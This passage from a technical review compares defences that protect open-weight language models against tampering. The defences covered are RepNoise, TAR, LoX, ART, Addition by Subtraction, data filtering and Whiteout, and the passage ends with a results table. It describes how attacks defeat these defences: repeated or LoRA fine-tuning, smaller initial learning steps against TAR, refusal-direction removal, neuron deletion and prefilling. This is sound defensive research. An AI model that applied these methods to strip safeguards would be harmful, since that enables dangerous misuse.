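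Other developers start by defending the weights against harmful fine-tuning. Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains a model until its activations for harmful examples look like random noise at every layer, which is meant to destroy the information that such fine-tuning would otherwise build on. The RepNoise paper reported that a protected Llama 2 still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

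Tampering attack resistance (TAR), which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced, rehearses the attack during training. At each step, the software simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how unsafe the resulting model is, and adjusts the original weights to make that result safer. It lowers

L_TAR(θ) = average over simulated attacks of L_safety(attack(θ)),

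where attack(θ) is the set of weights that the simulated attacker ends up with. A second term preserves performance on harmless text. The main version of TAR first hides knowledge about weapons, using a method similar to RepNoise, and then trains the model to keep it hidden. Its developers tested it against 28 fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps and called it the first method to hold up under such testing.

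Low-rank extrapolation (LoX) needs no simulated attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* lists it among the defences that protect safety-relevant parts of a model. It takes the difference ΔW between the safety-trained weights and the base weights, keeps the few rank-one matrices that account for most of it, and adds more of them:

W_new = W_aligned + α · (low-rank part of ΔW).

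Low-rank extrapolation moves the model further along ΔW, the direction that safety training took. Jain and colleagues tried a similar method without the low-rank restriction in their artificial language, and one of their models became more resistant to jailbreaks. Extrapolation might therefore help against both kinds of attack. It may be less useful against deliberate attacks, though, because harmful training removed Qwen's refusals while reversing at most a tiny part of its safety training. Moving a model further along ΔW does little to stop an attacker who changes the weights in another direction.

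### How small changes to a test reversed its result

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the original evaluations of RepNoise and TAR on the published models and found that minor changes to the evaluations were enough to make both defenses fail. The two methods had looked like strong evidence that developers could protect open weights.

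The original RepNoise code never shuffled the training data and always picked the most likely token, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues first changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them and running each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. When they replaced the original training code with a widely used library, the defence gave no visible protection.

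A single run is a poor test because an attacker can try again and keep the best result. An attack that works in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of working at least once in five runs.

TAR failed in the same way. The protected Llama 3 model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the score expected from guessing. In the original paper, two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated these three attacks, the best of five runs for each scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

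The original paper had also reported an average over its 28 attacks. Twenty of them were variations on the same kind of training with the same dataset. The two attacks that used LoRA broke the protection, as TAR's developers had found. An attacker would therefore use LoRA, but those two attacks made up only a fourteenth of the average.

Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks on TAR had failed. The protected model's gradients were enormous at the start of harmful training, so the first few steps appeared to move the weights too far and wreck the model. When the researchers began with smaller steps, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge came back in every run. TAR seems to have worked largely by making training unstable. This is an odd kind of protection if sharp directions in parameter space make refusal fragile, because it relies on making the weights more sensitive.

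The evaluation of TAR also depended on the prompt. An early version of the model, which was designed to withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, scored above 45% when the researchers simply put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the whole answer instead of comparing the probabilities of four letters. TAR's developers fixed this problem in a later model, but that model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3.

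Protecting one body of knowledge against weight changes also weakened the corrected model's refusals of other harmful requests. On one standard set, the share it answered rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, possibly because the new training had undone some of its earlier safety training.

Qi and colleagues ask developers to limit their claims about such defences to specified conditions, but don't conclude that the defences are useless. They compare them to safes, which testers certify against an expert using common tools for 15 minutes.

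Later work mostly supports their criticism. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. In their tests of RepNoise, prompt attacks recovered at most one percentage point of the hidden knowledge, even though RepNoise was not designed to stop them, while tampering recovered 36. TAR was an exception, with tampering recovering only eight points, but the protected model could barely write. It scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original Llama 3.

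### From fine-tuning to the refusal direction, and back

Fine-tuning and removing the refusal direction both change the weights, so protection might carry over between them more easily than between attacks that change the weights and attacks that use prompts. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested this with TAR and SEAM. SEAM trains a model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in opposing directions, which means that further training on harmful answers should also damage the model's ordinary abilities.

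Removing a refusal direction from an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B jailbroke it on 85% of requests in one benchmark. The rate was 73% when the model was protected with SEAM and 26% with TAR. These figures favour the attacker because the researchers tried 96 combinations of layer and strength and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. A single combination chosen in advance still worked on 58% of requests to the SEAM model. SEAM's defence is triggered by harmful training, so removing a direction, which involves no training, does not set it off.

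TAR's lower figure looks like protection carrying over from one attack to the other, but the model's general knowledge score had also dropped from 68.0% to 47.4%. In another experiment from the same study, all five of the tested defences against fine-tuning, including TAR, remained vulnerable to removal of the direction.

Prefilling raised the success rate by only four percentage points against each defended model. However, the researchers used one fixed opening, and Struppek and colleagues needed many different ones to break nearly every request, so the test is too weak to show that protection carried over.

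The researchers also tried the opposite approach, called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It removes a refusal direction during training and teaches the model to keep harmful answers unlikely even with that direction removed. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART lowered the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65%. It barely changed the success rate of harmful fine-tuning, which was 76.6% without ART and 76.8% with it. Combining ART with TAR lowered the rates to 67% for direction removal and 43% for fine-tuning.

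This is the most direct test so far of whether protecting the refusal direction also protects against harmful training, and it found no such protection. Direction removal still worked on most requests, so a stronger version of ART might have had some effect on fine-tuning. But if both attacks mainly worked by suppressing the same direction, a 34-point improvement against direction removal should have produced at least a small improvement against fine-tuning.

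### Spreading refusal over more of the network

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko built on the finding that a small share of a model's neurons produces much of its refusal behavior. Their method, Addition by Subtraction, identifies these neurons by comparing activations on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. It then switches the neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, while preference training teaches the model to refuse without them. Finally, it switches them all back on, so the model has both its old and its new ways of refusing.

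They measured success with a judge that scores answers from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (fully harmful). On Llama 3 8B, the defence cut the score of TwinBreak, the attack whose method they had used to find the neurons, from 0.81 to 0.11. It also worked against two edits it had not been trained against. The score for NeuroStrike, which finds and deletes neurons in a different way, fell from 0.84 to 0.03, and the score for removing the refusal direction fell from 0.75 to 0.05. The improvement was smaller on other models, and NeuroStrike still scored 0.44 against a protected Qwen3 model.

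Jailbreak prompts also became less effective, although the training included none. Across ten ways of rewriting harmful requests, such as role play and false claims of authority, the share that Llama 3 answered fell from 48.3% to 17.8%. This is the best example so far of a defense against weight changes also protecting against jailbreak prompts.

The extra preference training might explain some of this. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained a Gemma model on the same examples without switching off any neurons, TwinBreak's score fell from 0.71 to 0.52. It fell to 0.23 with the neurons switched off, so switching them off clearly helped against that attack. They did not report the same comparison for prompt attacks, so the drop in jailbreaks may come more from a thousand additional safety examples than from spreading refusal more widely through the network.

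Their results for Circuit Breakers suggest that resistance to prompts doesn't require such a spread. It lowered the success rate of the rewritten prompts to 16.1%, slightly lower than with Addition by Subtraction, but NeuroStrike scored 0.79 against it. Circuit Breakers did resist the other two edits, with scores of 0.16 for TwinBreak and 0.24 for removing the refusal direction.

An attacker who knows about Addition by Subtraction can respond by deleting more neurons. Tripling the number of rounds raised TwinBreak's score against the protected Llama 3 from 0.11 to 0.25, still far below the original 0.81. Fine-tuning might be a greater threat, because it can create new pathways that bypass whatever produces refusal, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko excluded it from their study.

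### Removing knowledge instead of training refusal

All these defences leave the model able to produce harmful answers, so an attacker only has to elicit them. A model that lacks the knowledge needed for those answers should resist both prompts and weight changes, even if an attack removes its refusals.

It is hard to tell whether a defense has removed knowledge from a model or only hidden it. Qi and colleagues propose a simple check: train the model on data that doesn't contain the knowledge and see whether it returns. RepNoise failed this check, since training on 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers. TAR also failed, since the model largely regained its biology knowledge after training on text the developers had chosen as safe to keep.

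Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about such threats. Che and colleagues report undoing leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, but the two studies used different models and tests, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

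A weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, as it might be if the model had a search tool. The attacker must first find the information, and nothing has to get past a refusal, so this isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense. But it reverses the usual pattern, in which changing the weights is the more powerful attack. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, and it does little about harmful requests that need no specialised knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter.

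*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for replacing personal details that a finished model has memorised, such as birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. Whiteout fine-tunes the model on about ten sentences that state a false value, such as an invented birthday, until the model gives that value instead of the real one. The false addresses don't exist, so they can't send anyone to a stranger's home.

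On three models with three or four billion weights, no attack recovered the real information, including GCG and compressing the weights. Ha and colleagues say GCG failed because the protected model doesn't refuse to answer, so there was no refusal to break. When they retrained the models on the true details of four of the five protected people, the fifth person's details did not come back. Training against the false statements produced only gibberish. A separate test detected the true value in the original model but not in the protected one.

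By Qi and colleagues' check, Whiteout does much better than RepNoise or TAR, but the tests used only five protected facts per model. An attack that could recover a third of all such facts would still have a 13% chance of recovering none of the five.

Whiteout is unlikely to work as well on dangerous knowledge. A birthday is a single fact, and a false one does no harm. Knowledge of how to make a weapon consists of many connected facts, most of which also appear in ordinary chemistry or biology, and replacing them with plausible errors would make the model unreliable for legitimate users. The result supports a narrower point, that attacks designed to break refusal are ineffective when a model's safety doesn't depend on refusing.

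### Results on inputs and weights

The table gives attack success rates before and after each defence, unless it says otherwise.

| Defence | Trained against | Input attacks | Weight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Perturbed activations | GCG 24% → 2%; prefilling 86.8% → 0% | Removing the refusal direction 92.5% → 91.0% |
| RepNoise | Harmful fine-tuning | Best prompt recovered 1 point of hidden knowledge | Best tampering attack recovered 36 points |
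| TAR | Harmful fine-tuning | Chat format raised an early version's biology score from 25% to over 45% | Best fine-tuning runs raised the score from 25% to over 60% |
| DeepRefusal | Removal of the refusal direction; harmful beginnings | GCG 24% → 2%; prefilling 86.8% → 0.4% | Removing the direction 92.5% → 0.2%; fine-tuning untested |
| ART | Removal of the refusal direction | Prefilling 20% → 5% on a small Gemma model | Removing the direction 99% → 65%; fine-tuning 76.6% → 76.8% |
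| Addition by Subtraction | Deletion of neurons | Rewritten prompts 48.3% → 17.8% | Removing the direction 0.75 → 0.05 (score); fine-tuning untested |
| Pretraining filtering | No attack; removes knowledge | Model can use dangerous information supplied in the prompt | Resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning |
| Whiteout | No attack; overwrites private facts | GCG 0% after the defence | Relearning and erasure 0% after the defence; harmful requests untested |
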